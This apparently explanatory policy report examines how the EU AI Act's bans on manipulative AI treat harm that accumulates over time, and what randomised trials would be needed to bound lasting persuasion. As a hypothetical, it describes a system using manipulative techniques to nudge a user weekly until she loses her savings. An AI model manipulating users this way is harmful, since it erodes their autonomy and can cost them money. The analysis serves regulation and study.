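The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, bans certain kinds of manipulation and addresses harm that builds up. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal or manipulative techniques that significantly distort people's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. All the conditions must hold at once. Article 5(1)(b) applies a similar test to systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

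The Act mentions time in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Neither the recital nor the article sets a time period or an amount of harm. A provider need not have intended the harm. But under the recital, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control.

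This is closest to a total bound, but it limits harm rather than changes in belief. A system that shifted opinion on the tram by 10 points for a year would probably fall outside the ban if nobody suffered significant harm. A system that used manipulative techniques to nudge someone every week until she lost her savings could fall within it, even if no single conversation did much damage.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the bans. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique and a significant loss of the ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. The distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on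 Prohibited AI Practices*. Under *Recital 29*, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Causation becomes harder to show as time passes, because more things will have influenced the person. A randomised comparison with a long follow-up could show causation for a group of users, but not for one individual. Taking foreseeability into account also gives providers a reason not to measure delayed effects, since a provider that never measured them might find it easier to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

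The tests that developers run are very different from this legal standard. Akbulut and colleagues looked within a single session for changes well short of significant harm, mainly because inflicting such harm in an experiment would be unethical. Experience with the law is also brief. In a 2026 report on whether to revise the list of banned practices, the European Commission says its assessment is limited because the Act entered into force so recently.

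### The evidence each form needs and who pays for it

Each guarantee needs a randomized comparison between people who use the system and people in the reference condition, but the other requirements differ a good deal.

| Guarantee | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Immediate bound | A survey straight after the interaction |
| Fixed-date bound | A survey on the promised date, with an estimate of how much the missing people could change the result |
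| Continuous bound | Surveys on many dates, with a limit on how fast the effect can change between them |
| Decision bound | Records of what people in both groups actually chose |
| Total bound | Enough dates to estimate the whole curve up to the horizon |

For the continuous and total bounds, researchers should survey a different randomly chosen group of people on each date, so that earlier surveys do not act as reminders. A safe system can also easily fail a continuous bound by chance, because it has to pass on every date. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Larger samples reduce this risk but cost more.

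To check a bound on decisions, researchers can use a seller's records to see what people bought, but they can't look up how people voted because ballots are secret. They can instead ask people how they voted, or vary exposure by area and compare the official results. The second method requires many areas.

Long follow-ups are expensive mainly because participants drop out. If half drop out within a year, a researcher would have to recruit 10,400 people to end up with 2,600 in each of two groups. That is slightly more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine of their studies combined.

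Measuring how long manipulation lasts may also harm participants. Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a debrief that included a video and a compulsory quiz, so a later survey would measure only the influence that had survived the debrief. Researchers can justify delaying a debrief only when the belief is harmless, so they are least able to measure directly how long the most dangerous kinds of manipulation last.

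Mitchell and colleagues write that academic institutions produce and fund the controlled studies, while private companies own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data. The companies' data cannot replace trials, because they do not show what users would have believed otherwise. Simulated users are cheaper, but simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

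A developer could run a long trial more cheaply than a university. For example, it could give a new feature to a random half of willing users several months before the rest, and survey both halves. The developer also profits from the system, which is a good reason to make it pay for the trial. An outside body would need to control the random assignment and the analysis, because the developer benefits from a short time horizon and favourable results over time.

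A one-year guarantee needs a one-year study, however well funded, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers could instead follow users of an older model for a year, measure only the first month for the new one, and assume that its effects change in the same way after that. They can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two models' effects fade alike in the first month. So far the assumption has little support for political persuasion, since the one-month estimates from the 2025 study of policy conversations cover only GPT-4o.
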